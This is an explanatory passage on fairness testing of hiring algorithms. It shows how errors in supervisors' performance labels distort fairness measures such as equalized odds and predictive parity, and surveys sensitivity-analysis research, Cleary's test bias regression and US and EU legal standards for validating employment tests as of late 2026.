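Researchers who studied pymetrics could compare how often its software recommended Black and white applicants overall, but not how often it recommended the Black and white applicants who would have done the job well. An employer making the second comparison will usually judge who does the job well by the same label it used to train the model, so an error in the label can distort the fairness test as well as the model.

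### Five fairness measures

Suppose the parcel company's model either selects or rejects each person, and the company labels each worker as good or poor. In the formulas below, *S* means selected, *L* means labelled good, and A and B are two groups. The vertical bar means "among", so P(*S* | A) is the share of group A that the model selects.

- **Demographic parity:** P(*S* | A) = P(*S* | B). The model selects the same share of each group. This does not use the label.
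- **Impact ratio:** P(*S* | B) / P(*S* | A), where A is the group with the highest selection rate. This does not use the label either.
- **Equal opportunity:** P(*S* | *L*, A) = P(*S* | *L*, B). The model selects the same share of the people labelled good in each group, which is called the true positive rate. This uses the label.
- **Equalized odds:** equal opportunity holds, and P(*S* | not *L*, A) = P(*S* | not *L*, B). The model also selects the same share of the people labelled poor, which is the false positive rate. This uses the label.
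- **Predictive parity:** P(*L* | *S*, A) = P(*L* | *S*, B). Among the people the model selects, the same share of each group is labelled good. This uses the label.

The warning level of .80 for the impact ratio, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from US federal guidelines issued in 1978. The rule is rough because the ratio depends heavily on what share of applicants the employer selects. If scores follow a bell curve and group B's average is .27 of a standard deviation below group A's, the ratio is .94 when 90 percent of A passes the cut-off, .79 when half of A passes, and .60 when 10 percent passes.

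Demographic parity is popular partly because it is easy to check. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) notes that many legal and professional frameworks use it because it needs no ground truth.

### An unfair model that passes and a fair model that fails

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 workers, of whom 500 are truly good. The labels in A are all correct, but in B supervisors label 100 of the good workers as poor. B therefore has 400 workers labelled good and 600 labelled poor.

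An error of that size is plausible. Black employees' measured performance is on average .27 of a standard deviation lower than white employees'. The evidence does not establish that bias explains the whole gap, but if it did, bias would push about 106 of every 1,000 Black workers below the score of the average white worker.

In the first hypothetical case, the model selects 80 percent of the people labelled good and 20 percent of those labelled poor in both groups, whether or not the label is right. This could happen if the features include references from earlier managers who shared the supervisors' prejudice.

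Another model might instead select by true quality, choosing 80 percent of the truly good workers and 20 percent of the truly poor ones in both groups, whatever their labels.

| | Follows labels: A | Follows labels: B | Follows quality: A | Follows quality: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone selected | 50% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those labelled good selected | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
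| Share of those labelled poor selected | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those selected who are labelled good | 80% | 73% | 80% | 64% |
| Share of truly good workers selected | 80% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of truly poor workers selected | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The company can't see the last two rows. Measured against the label, the model that follows labels satisfies equalized odds exactly. But it selects only 20 of the 100 mislabelled workers, so a good worker in B has a 68 percent chance of selection, compared with 80 percent in A. The impact ratio is .88, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio would fall to .80 only if supervisors mislabelled a third of B's good workers, and a good worker in B would then have a 60 percent chance of selection.

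The model that follows quality treats good workers in both groups alike, yet it fails equalized odds. The 600 people labelled poor in B include 100 good workers. The model rightly selects 80 of them, and it also selects 100 truly poor workers, so its false positive rate is 180 out of 600, or 30 percent, against 20 percent in A. Predictive parity is even more misleading here, because both models fail it and the fair one fails by a wider margin.

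Trying to fix the apparent problem would make good workers in B less likely to be selected. To bring the 30 percent down to 20 percent, the company would have to reject 60 of the 180 people it had selected from those labelled poor in B. If it picked the 60 at random, about 27 would be good workers, and a good worker's chance of selection in B would fall from 80 to 75 percent.

The faulty labels can also make two fairness measures appear to conflict. If a model satisfies equalized odds, the gap in selection rates between the groups is:

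(true positive rate − false positive rate) × difference in the share labelled good

For the model that follows labels, the gap in selection rates is (.80 − .20) × (.50 − .40) = .06, the difference between 50 and 44 percent. As Bargh and colleagues show, a model can therefore satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups have equal shares of people labelled good, or if the model is no better than chance. In this example the groups are in fact equally good, so a useful model could satisfy both measures, but an analyst who trusted the labels would conclude that it couldn't.

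### Random errors and errors against one group

Label errors unrelated to group membership do less damage, but they still do some. Suppose supervisors get 10 percent of labels wrong in each group, at random and in both directions. The model that follows quality will then appear to select 74 percent of good workers and 26 percent of poor ones, when the true figures are 80 and 20 percent. The errors are the same size in A and B, so the comparison between the groups is still correct.

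That depends on the groups having the same share of good workers. If only 200 of the 1,000 people in B were truly good, the same 10 percent error would give apparent rates of 62 and 22 percent in B. When a group has fewer good workers, a larger share of the people labelled good are mislabelled poor workers. The model would look unfair to B's good workers even though it selected 80 percent of them, as in A.

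Random errors can also be more common in one group, perhaps because supervisors know its members less well. If half of each group were good workers, A's labels were all correct, and 20 percent of B's good workers and 20 percent of its poor workers were mislabelled, the apparent true and false positive rates would be 80 and 20 percent in A but 68 and 32 percent in B. This difference could arise even if supervisors were not prejudiced against B.

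The two kinds of error also have different effects on what a model learns. If 10 percent of labels in both groups are wrong at random, an applicant with a 75 percent chance of being good has a 70 percent chance of being labelled good, and one with a 60 percent chance has a 58 percent chance. Both probabilities move towards 50 percent, but the applicants stay in the same order, so a model trained on these labels would still rank people correctly, given enough data.

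If supervisors instead mislabel a fifth of B's good workers, an applicant from B with a 75 percent chance of being good has only a 60 percent chance of being labelled good. A model that learned this would rank that applicant the same as one from A whose true chance was 60 percent. If the company interviewed everyone with a predicted chance of at least 70 percent, applicants from B would need a true chance of at least 87.5 percent. Training on more data would make the model's estimate of this penalty more precise but would not remove it.

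### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels on purpose

In real hiring data nobody knows which labels are wrong. Researchers can instead take existing data, treat its labels as correct and then introduce errors. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), using seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on data with the original labels.

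The table shows how many percentage points lower the true positive rate was for the disadvantaged group. The last column shows how well a program could predict people's group from the other features, where .50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect.

| Data | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | Guessing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (women and men) | 8 | 21 | 55 | .93 |
| Chest X-rays (women and men) | 1 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
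| Employment (other races and white people) | 5 | 5 | 9 | .68 |
| Reoffending (Black and white defendants) | 17 | 21 | 15 | .69 |

Changing a fifth of the labels, the same share as in the parcel example, more than doubled the gap in the income data but left it unchanged in the employment data. The last column largely explains this difference. A model can penalise a group only if it can distinguish its members from other people. Otherwise it lowers its predictions for everybody, and the true positive rate falls in the advantaged group as well.

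Ceccon and colleagues found that removing the feature that most revealed people's group greatly reduced unfairness in the income data but made almost no difference in the employment data. An employer who tries this may also lose information about how well people would do the job.

In these experiments, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely usually made little difference when the group's labels were correct. When 20 percent of its favourable labels were wrong, leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but most of those differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The results are too weak to justify excluding anyone, but they do give a reason to check the labels before collecting more data from the group, which is a common proposal.

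An employer would probably not notice any of this, because its test data have the same errors. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives an example from software that marks which parts of a picture belong to an object. When the researchers raised the level of label corruption in a set of face photographs from 50 to 75 percent, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percent when measured on the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 percent when measured on the correct ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect".

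Pictures of faces are very different from job ratings, so employers can't assume that label errors will affect a hiring model in the same way. But the result clearly shows that a fairness measure can improve while the true gap gets worse.

### How large the hidden gap could be

An auditor who distrusts the labels can still work out which true gaps are possible for a given number of errors. This is called sensitivity analysis. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derived the formulas for tools that predict reoffending, where the label is a new arrest and some people reoffend without getting caught. Mislabelled good workers play the same part in the mathematics as uncaught offenders. Within one group:

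true positive rate = (labelled good and selected + mislabelled and selected) / (all labelled good + all mislabelled)

In B, the model that follows labels selected 320 of the 400 people labelled good. If the auditor thinks that supervisors also mislabelled 100 good workers in B as bad, but does not know which ones, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 64 percent (320/500), if the model selected none of them, to 84 percent (420/500), if it selected all of them. The rate in A is 80 percent, so the model could be selecting good workers in B at a much lower rate than in A or at a slightly higher one. With only 20 mislabelled workers, the range narrows to between 76 and 81 percent.

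The auditor can also calculate how many labelling errors it would take to overturn a finding. The model that follows quality had false positive rates of 20 and 30 percent when measured against the label. This gap would disappear only if supervisors had mislabelled at least 75 of the good workers in B, or about one in six. The auditor can then look for evidence on whether supervisors make that many mistakes, which is more useful than debating whether the labels are biased in general.

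With real data, the range of possible values can be very wide. Fogliato and colleagues re-examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Its scores ranked white defendants with an accuracy of about .69, where .50 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. If another 5 percent of white defendants had reoffended without getting caught, the true accuracy could be from .63 to .76. If another 12 percent had, it could be from .51 to .84, which means the tool could be nearly useless or good.

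Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this kind of analysis into a general method. One of their examples is a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from résumés, then checks its fairness against other performance reviews. They draw a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what:

- A person's group can affect their features.
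- The group and the features can affect both their true quality and the model's prediction.
- True quality affects the label, but so can the group and perhaps the features.

The auditor sees only each person's group, label and prediction, and chooses the largest share of labels that could plausibly be wrong. A computer then searches all the possibilities that fit the diagram and the data for the smallest and largest true gap. Fawkes and colleagues got the same ranges as the COMPAS study when they used its assumptions. The auditor can also change the assumptions, for example by allowing errors in only one direction, without deriving new formulas.

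They tried the method on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use, training 18 models for each with three kinds of machine learning and six fairness measures. They also looked at two other problems: people missing from the data, and policies that affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default.

Demographic parity was the least sensitive to errors in the data, and predictive parity the most. Equalized odds was more sensitive than either of the two error rates it combines, because Fawkes and colleagues measured it by whichever rate had the larger gap between groups. On the income data, with up to 5 percent of labels wrong and 5 percent of people missing, the gap in equalized odds could reach its maximum possible value.

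These are worst cases, and actual errors may not be arranged in the most damaging way. The order of the measures also varied between datasets, and only one dataset, on promotions, clearly concerned decisions by an employer. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a small measured gap as proof of fairness when nobody has checked the labels.

The ranges become much narrower if the auditor assumes more about the errors, but they can be falsely reassuring if those assumptions are wrong. Fawkes and colleagues advise starting with as few assumptions as possible, so that the auditor can see how much each added assumption changes the result.

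### When equal opportunity survives a biased label

Some fairness measures are robust to some label errors even though they are calculated from the label. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analysed a mathematical model of a company that trains an algorithm on biased labels but requires it to satisfy a fairness measure. Each applicant has a score, and the company picks a cut-off for each group that maximises its profit while satisfying the measure. The labels are biased because an earlier decision-maker wrongly labelled a fixed share of the disadvantaged group's qualified members as unqualified.

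When judged by people's true qualifications, the resulting decisions provably still satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity. They do not satisfy equal false positive rates, so they usually do not satisfy equalized odds.

The label errors don't affect demographic parity, which depends only on who is selected. They also leave equal opportunity unchanged, because they mislabel the same share of qualified people at every score. If 40 percent of B's qualified members score above 60, then 40 percent of those still labelled qualified also do. The false positive rate changes because the mislabelled people, who tend to have high scores, now count as unqualified.

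Equal opportunity is less robust than demographic parity to a different error, in which the decision-maker labels unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified. Demographic parity still holds in this case, but equal opportunity usually fails. In the income data, each time Liao and Naghizadeh relabelled another 10 percent of low-earning men as high earners, the true gap in equal opportunity grew by about 5 percentage points, while the gap in selection rates under demographic parity hardly changed.

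Equal opportunity has a narrower advantage over demographic parity when qualified members of the disadvantaged group are mislabelled. These errors lead the company to raise its cut-offs for both groups and turn away people it would have accepted with correct labels. Liao and Naghizadeh show that the disadvantaged group's cut-off rises less under equal opportunity, at least when errors are rare and few enough members of the group are qualified.

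They also found that an imperfect constraint can be much better than none. In data on credit scores, a lender that only maximised profit would have rejected all Black applicants even at fairly low error rates, but every fairness measure they tried prevented that.

The proof that equal opportunity still holds when labels contain errors assumes that mislabelled good workers have the same average score as other good workers in their group. Fawkes and colleagues reached essentially the same condition in another way. If the only errors are good workers labelled poor, the true positive rate measured on the label is correct as long as the model selects mislabelled good workers as often as correctly labelled ones. The model that follows quality meets this condition, so its measured rate of 80 percent in group B is correct. The model that follows labels selects mislabelled good workers less often,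 so its actual rate is 68 percent rather than the measured 80.

In hiring, this condition will often fail. Suppose supervisors mark people down for an accent or a career break. If the model also has data on accents or career breaks, it will learn to give those people low scores. It will then reject the same good workers whose labels are wrong, and equal opportunity will look satisfied when it isn't.

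Liao and Naghizadeh's other assumptions also limit what an employer can conclude from the result. They assume that one group's labels are entirely correct, and their experiments treat the original records as correct. The company in their model uses different cut-offs for different groups, which US law forbids for employment tests when the groups are defined by race or sex.

### Cleary's regression test

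Psychologists had already met this problem when they tried to define a fair test. Cleary (1968), in *Test Bias*, examined whether a college admission test predicted grades equally well for Black and white students. Under her definition, a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for members of one group. The usual way to check this for an employment test is to fit the equation:

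performance = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × group + *d* × score × group

Group is coded 0 for A and 1 for B. If *c* and *d* are both zero, people with the same score perform equally well on average in both groups. If *c* is negative, members of B perform worse on average than members of A with the same score, so a single prediction line for both groups would overestimate B's performance. If *d* is not zero, performance changes with the score at a different rate in each group.

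Cleary's test assumes that the criterion, usually supervisors' ratings, is unbiased. Suppose workers in A and B with the same test score perform equally well, but supervisors rate members of B .27 of a standard deviation too low. Then *c* will be −.27. The analyst will conclude that the test overpredicts B's performance and may recommend lowering the predictions for its members, which would disadvantage them a second time.

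Bias in a test and bias in performance ratings can also cancel out. Suppose groups A and B are equally good at the job, but the test puts B's members .80 of a standard deviation too low, and each standard deviation on the test goes with .30 of a standard deviation in performance. Accurate performance records would show members of B doing .24 of a standard deviation better than members of A with the same score, and Cleary's test would detect the bias. If supervisors also rate B's members .24 of a standard deviation too low, the difference disappears and Cleary's test no longer detects the bias.

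Predictive parity can mislead in the same way, because it also asks whether the same decision goes with the same outcome in both groups.

Fogliato and colleagues examined a similar regression for tools that predict reoffending. COMPAS passed, since Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates. But if 4 percent of white defendants had reoffended without getting caught, the tool might fail. If 7 percent had, it might fail regardless of which white defendants they were.

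They also built a tool from Pennsylvania sentencing data. It failed the test because it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest, but that result could disappear if just 3 percent of the white offenders had reoffended without being caught. In both cases, a modest racial difference in how often reoffenders get caught could reverse the conclusion. Fairness conclusions based on supervisors' ratings could be just as fragile.

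### Checking selection rates without a label

One way to avoid label errors is to use only fairness measures that don't need a label, such as demographic parity and the impact ratio. A supervisor's mistake can't change the impact ratio of decisions the company has already made, and anyone with a list of applicants and outcomes can calculate it. But neither measure shows whether the company is selecting the right people.

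Suppose the parcel company uses a good model to select 400 good workers and 100 poor ones from group A. It picks 500 members of group B by lottery, getting about 250 good workers and 250 poor ones. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, but a good worker has an 80 percent chance of being selected in A and a 50 percent chance in B. The poor results among B's hires could later strengthen the prejudice against B.

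Passing two fairness measures at once may not mean much either. Bargh and colleagues give an invented example of a bank that selects mortgage applications for closer examination. In both age groups, the bank selects 30 percent of the people who will repay and 30 percent of those who won't. This satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but it is no better than selecting applications at random.

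A low impact ratio doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate, but it gives the company a reason to examine both the model and the label. A higher ratio, such as .88, doesn't rule out a serious problem.

### Using several labels

Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers look for several possible labels and compare them. Gala and colleagues suggest asking various managers which employees they consider good, or combining measures such as sales, length of stay and time to promotion.

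This can work well if the labels go wrong for different reasons. Suppose supervisors mislabel 100 of B's 500 good workers, and parcel counts independently mislabel 100 of the same 500. About 20 good workers will be labelled poor on both measures. Another 160 will have one good label and one poor one, and the company should recheck their records.

A second label doesn't help the company if it misses the same 100 workers as the first. That could easily happen with ratings and promotions, because the same managers often decide both, or with ratings and parcel counts, if prejudiced managers also give B's members the heaviest parcels. Disagreement between two labels is therefore more informative than agreement, because it is good evidence that at least one is wrong or that they measure different things.

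A company that combines two labels must also choose which mistakes matter more. If it counts a worker as good whenever either label is good, it will correctly classify most of the good workers who were mislabelled, but it will also count more poor workers as good because one of their labels was wrong.

### Correcting the labels by formula

Other methods keep the label and try to correct for its errors. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which is about models trained on records such as past hiring decisions and evaluators' ratings, lists several from earlier research. Developers can give some records more weight, adjust training to allow for different error rates in different groups, or remove selected features.

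All of these need some assumption about the errors. If the parcel company knew that supervisors had mislabelled a fifth of B's good workers at random, it could divide the predicted chances for B by .80, which would correctly raise a prediction of 60 percent to 75 percent. But if the supervisors had made no mistakes, the same correction would overstate the chances of everyone in B by a quarter.

The company can't tell from the labels alone whether a group with 400 people labelled good has 500 good workers and a biased supervisor, or 400 good workers and a fair one. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning measure for label bias based on how well a model separates favourable from unfavourable cases in each group. The measure rose in most of their datasets as they added errors, though barely in the reoffending data. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from data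 that accurately reflect a difference between groups.

### Rechecking a sample of workers

The company can learn more by measuring some workers again with a better method. It could ask them to do a typical task and have somebody score the result without knowing who did it. A rating from another supervisor would be cheaper but might repeat the same prejudice.

In the example, 100 of the 600 people labelled poor in B are actually good. If the company accurately rechecked 60 of the 600 at random, it would expect to find about 10 mistakes. Allowing for chance, it could estimate that between about 45 and 155 of the 600 were mislabelled. Rechecking 240 people would narrow this to between about 80 and 120. The company should also recheck some people labelled good, and do the same in A, because mistakes in A's favour would also distort the comparison.

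Knowing the share of wrong labels would not be enough to judge their effect on fairness measures. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) stresses that the consequences of a label error depend on its direction. Labelling 50 good workers as poor and 50 poor workers as good would leave the total labelled good unchanged, but it could still change every fairness measure that uses the label. The paper proposes predicting which labels experts would correct, then using those predictions to choose the records whose review would reduce uncertainty the most. This could take less work than rechecking a random sample.

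The company can also use the rechecked workers to test its model. If the model selects 80 percent of the correctly labelled good workers but only 20 percent of the mislabelled ones, it has probably learned the supervisors' bias. With 10 mislabelled workers, it would select about two instead of eight, a difference large enough to notice even in a small sample. Rechecking current workers can't supply labels for people the company rejected, so the selective labels problem remains.

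## What courts and regulators accept as proof that a test is job-related

Few employers would recheck their workers' ratings without an outside reason, such as the risk of a discrimination claim in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. When a test rejects one group much more often than another, the employer may have to prove in court that the test is related to the job, which usually requires some record of how people performed. The case law is evidence of which records judges will accept, but not of whether the tests worked.

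### Griggs and Albemarle

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina power station that had kept its Black employees in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new employees in every department except labour to pass two written aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. It had not studied whether either requirement predicted good work. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were still doing their jobs well.

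The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled unanimously against the company, because the requirements excluded far more Black applicants and neither had a significant link to job performance. The Court wrote that a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". Under this rule, called disparate-impact liability, an employer can break the law without intending to discriminate if a neutral-looking practice excludes more of one group and is not related to the job.

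Unlike Duke Power, the paper mill in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) had a validation study, so the Court had to decide whether it was good enough. Shortly before the trial, the mill hired a psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study that company officials ran themselves. They gave the mill's two intelligence tests to current employees in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors compared every pair of workers within each group and picked the better one.

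In Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody, supervisors were asked little more than who did the better job. The Court objected that nobody could know what the supervisors had considered, whether they had all considered the same things, or whether any of them had applied a stable standard. That worry was reasonable, since Rotundo and Sackett later found that managers who read the same profiles weighted task performance and misconduct very differently.

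The Court had three other objections. The study covered jobs near the top of each career ladder, but the mill used the tests for people starting at the bottom. The workers studied were experienced and white, while many applicants were inexperienced and not white. The tests correlated significantly with the rankings in some groups of jobs but not others.

The last objection, that the results were patchy, is weaker than it looks because the groups were small. They averaged roughly ten people, and at that size a correlation must reach .63 to be statistically significant. A test with a true correlation of .30 would reach that in only about one group in eight, so even a fairly good test would probably give patchy results. But the mill had to prove that its tests were job-related, and it couldn't do that with groups that small.

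Albemarle made the quality of the label a legal question. But an employer could meet most of the Court's objections by giving supervisors clear instructions, studying the right jobs and using a larger sample, even if its supervisors all shared the same prejudice.

A year later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court was much less demanding. It accepted a verbal test for police recruits because the scores predicted results in the training course, and did not require evidence that they predicted performance as a police officer. The National Research Council uses training grades as an example of a deficient criterion. The case was decided under the Constitution and other statutes, not Title VII. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices wrote that employers do not always need a formal validation study, even for a standardised test.

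### What the Uniform Guidelines require of a criterion

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group, the Guidelines treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They recognise three kinds of evidence:

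| Evidence | What the employer has to show | Example at the parcel company |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of work behaviour | Applicants who score higher on a questionnaire later sort more parcels |
| Content | The test represents important parts of the job | Applicants for forklift jobs drive a forklift around a loading bay |
| Construct | The test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job | A questionnaire measures conscientiousness, and conscientious workers do better |

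Content evidence appeals to employers because it lets them defend a test, such as the forklift test, without records of anyone's performance. But the Guidelines don't allow an employer to defend a test of intelligence, personality or leadership this way, because linking those traits to the work takes too much inference. A company whose software scores applicants for conscientiousness would therefore need performance data.

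The Guidelines' rules on job-performance data address many of the problems with labels. The performance measures used to check a test must represent important work behaviours or outcomes. Employers must keep test scores from influencing the judgments used to check the test, so they can't show supervisors an algorithm's scores before the supervisors rate people. Because subjective evaluations may be biased, employers should develop rating methods and instructions to raters carefully, and look hardest for bias when groups differ significantly in measured performance.

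An employer may validate a test against production rate, error rate, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis, if it can show that the measure matters in its workplace. Length of service doesn't measure performance under the psychologists' definition, but a call centre that loses half its staff in 99 days could still validate a test against it. A test can therefore be job-related in law without predicting how well people work.

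Under the Guidelines, scores generally count as related to the criterion if the correlation is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. There is no minimum correlation, so a weak one can qualify if the study is large enough. The correlation has to reach about .20 with 100 workers, but only about .045 with the parcel company's 2,000. The Guidelines partly compensate for this by calling for close review when a large study finds only a low correlation and the test has a large adverse impact.

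None of these checks would reliably catch an error that supervisors share. At the earlier hypothetical company, a kind of charm correlated at .35 with one supervisor's ratings and not at all with performance. A study of 100 workers there would very probably find a significant correlation between charm and ratings. The employer could then present a charm test as valid, even if it had checked the ratings for bias as instructed.

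The Guidelines are strictest about marketing. An employer can't use a test's name or reputation, the seller's credentials, promotional literature or testimonials as proof that the test is job-related. Several of the vendor accuracy claims that outside auditors examined would fail for that reason alone.

### The psychologists' own standards

The American Psychological Association approved the fifth edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* as official guidance in August 2018. The *Principles* treats validity as a single concept that several sources of evidence can support, whereas the Guidelines divide it into three types. It is also more open to meta-analysis, which helps employers who hire too few people to run their own study.

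The two documents largely agree on criteria. SIOP tells its members to choose a criterion because it is relevant, reliable and free from contamination, not because it is available. The car-finance team that Passi and Barocas observed did nearly the opposite. SIOP also cautions that a difference between groups' scores on a criterion does not by itself prove the criterion is biased.

The *Principles* have no legal force of their own. The California State Personnel Board noted that courts had used an earlier edition as a source of technical information and had deferred to it.

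### The Justice Department's opinion

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, rejected most of the Guidelines' approach. The office concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact is unconstitutional and that its validation rules are unlawful.

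The Office argues from the premise that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. If an employer risks a lawsuit whenever that happens, the Office argues, it has a reason to adjust its decisions by race to avoid one. The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it, and the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

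To avoid striking the statute down, the Office reads it narrowly. Disparate impact becomes a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court had recently read part of the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Three limits follow:

- Selection procedures such as aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are presumptively job-related. Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
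- The person suing must prove that the particular practice caused the gap between groups.
- That person must also identify an alternative that works equally well for the employer, costs included, and has less impact.

The Office also objects to the amount of paperwork the Guidelines require. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content validity study and 25 for a construct validity study. It cites as overbearing the requirements that employers fully describe every criterion and how they measured it, and that they report any statistical adjustments for unreliability or range restriction.

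The complaint about cost has some merit. The average position in the pymetrics records would yield about 48 hires, far too few for a convincing study, and the Guidelines' provisions for borrowing other employers' studies only partly solve that problem. But the two examples are badly chosen, because nobody can tell what a validity figure refers to without a description of the criterion, and adjustments for range restriction can change the figure a lot.

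Under the opinion, an employer also no longer has to show that a test is related to the job, as the company had to in Albemarle. A plausible business reason is enough, because it makes a discriminatory motive unlikely. Since an employer can sincerely adopt a useless test, a tool that infers conscientiousness and correlates with performance at .06, or at zero, would probably pass, and the accuracy of the label would hardly matter. The opinion therefore removes much of the pressure to check whether employers are hiring based on performance, although Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the Justice Department's announcement that businesses could now "hire based on performance".

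### The former officials' reply

Former EEOC leaders, including past chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out their main arguments. They deny that Title VII was ever only about motive, because since 1964 it has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They note that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's concurrence in Ricci, which no other justice joined, and that the majority had already reconciled the two parts of the statute. They add that Callais was about the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, a very different setting.

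They also think disparate-impact law gives employers one of their few reasons to examine automated hiring tools. To them, the opinion seems designed to give employers wide freedom to use screening tools, including AI, without validating them against the job.

The former officials make the stronger argument about the presumption of job-relatedness. In 1989 the Supreme Court left the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff, and Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Once a plaintiff has proved a disparate impact, the employer must "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Office recounts this history, but a presumption in the employer's favour undoes most of what Congress changed. The Office cites Albemarle only on alternative practices and does not discuss the Court's criticism of the supervisors' rankings in that case.

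The Office's stronger argument is that the statute defines neither "job related" nor "business necessity". Courts could reasonably accept less than a full validation study, as four justices suggested in 1988, but that would not justify presuming that every aptitude test is acceptable. The National Women's Law Center (2026) warns that the changes would make it easier to exclude capable workers, which is likely if employers respond by adopting tests they have never checked.

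### Which rules are still in force

Federal agencies have acted on the opinion, but they can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but still requires federal hiring methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis, which expects it to have limited practical impact on private employers.

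The EEOC is moving to rescind its part of the Guidelines in two steps, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). It planned to rescind the validation framework through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, without inviting public comment. A separate proposal, which requires public comment, would end the duty to keep validation records and data on selection by race and sex. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission was under White House review by October. The EEOC had apparently not published a final rule by early December.

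| | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on a private employer |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, with the 1991 amendments | In force | Applicants can sue, and the employer must prove job-relatedness |
| Griggs and Albemarle | Not overruled | Lower courts must follow them |
| Uniform Guidelines | Rescission by the EEOC pending | Still the standard method for proving validity |
| Justice Department opinion | Guides federal agencies | Does not bind courts |
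| OPM rule | In effect | Covers federal hiring only |

The EEOC has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to National Law Review, but private lawsuits and state enforcement continue. Lawyers and labour economists told Bloomberg Government (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026) that the DOJ opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring their tests, though some had seen fewer new clients asking for broad audits in recent years. Some legal scholars expect the opinion to be used to ask the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

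If the rescission happens, employers will have the same burden of proof but no official way to meet it. SIOP strongly opposes rescission for roughly this reason. It argues that rescission would make it harder for employers to defend against legal challenges and could lead to worse hiring. SIOP's members design and validate tests for a living, so they have a stake in the outcome, but the prediction about lawsuits seems right.

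Judges may keep using the Guidelines' principles anyway. In Albemarle, the Supreme Court judged the paper mill's study against an earlier set of EEOC guidelines, so a court that no longer defers to the agency could give that part of the decision less weight. But a judge doesn't need a regulation to object, as the Court did, that nobody knew what the supervisors were ranking.

### Selection rates in New York, data quality in Europe

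New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires no evidence that a hiring tool predicts job performance. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio. Because the audit uses no performance labels, a tool that scored candidates at random would do very well on it.

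For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median of everyone tested. An employer that interviews only the top tenth may have a much lower impact ratio than the published one, because the ratio usually falls as the cut-off rises.

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment and selection software as high-risk and requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must examine the data for bias and address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For a tool trained on supervisors' ratings, addressing those assumptions comes close to examining whether the ratings measure performance. Developers must also declare the tool's accuracy in its instructions for use.

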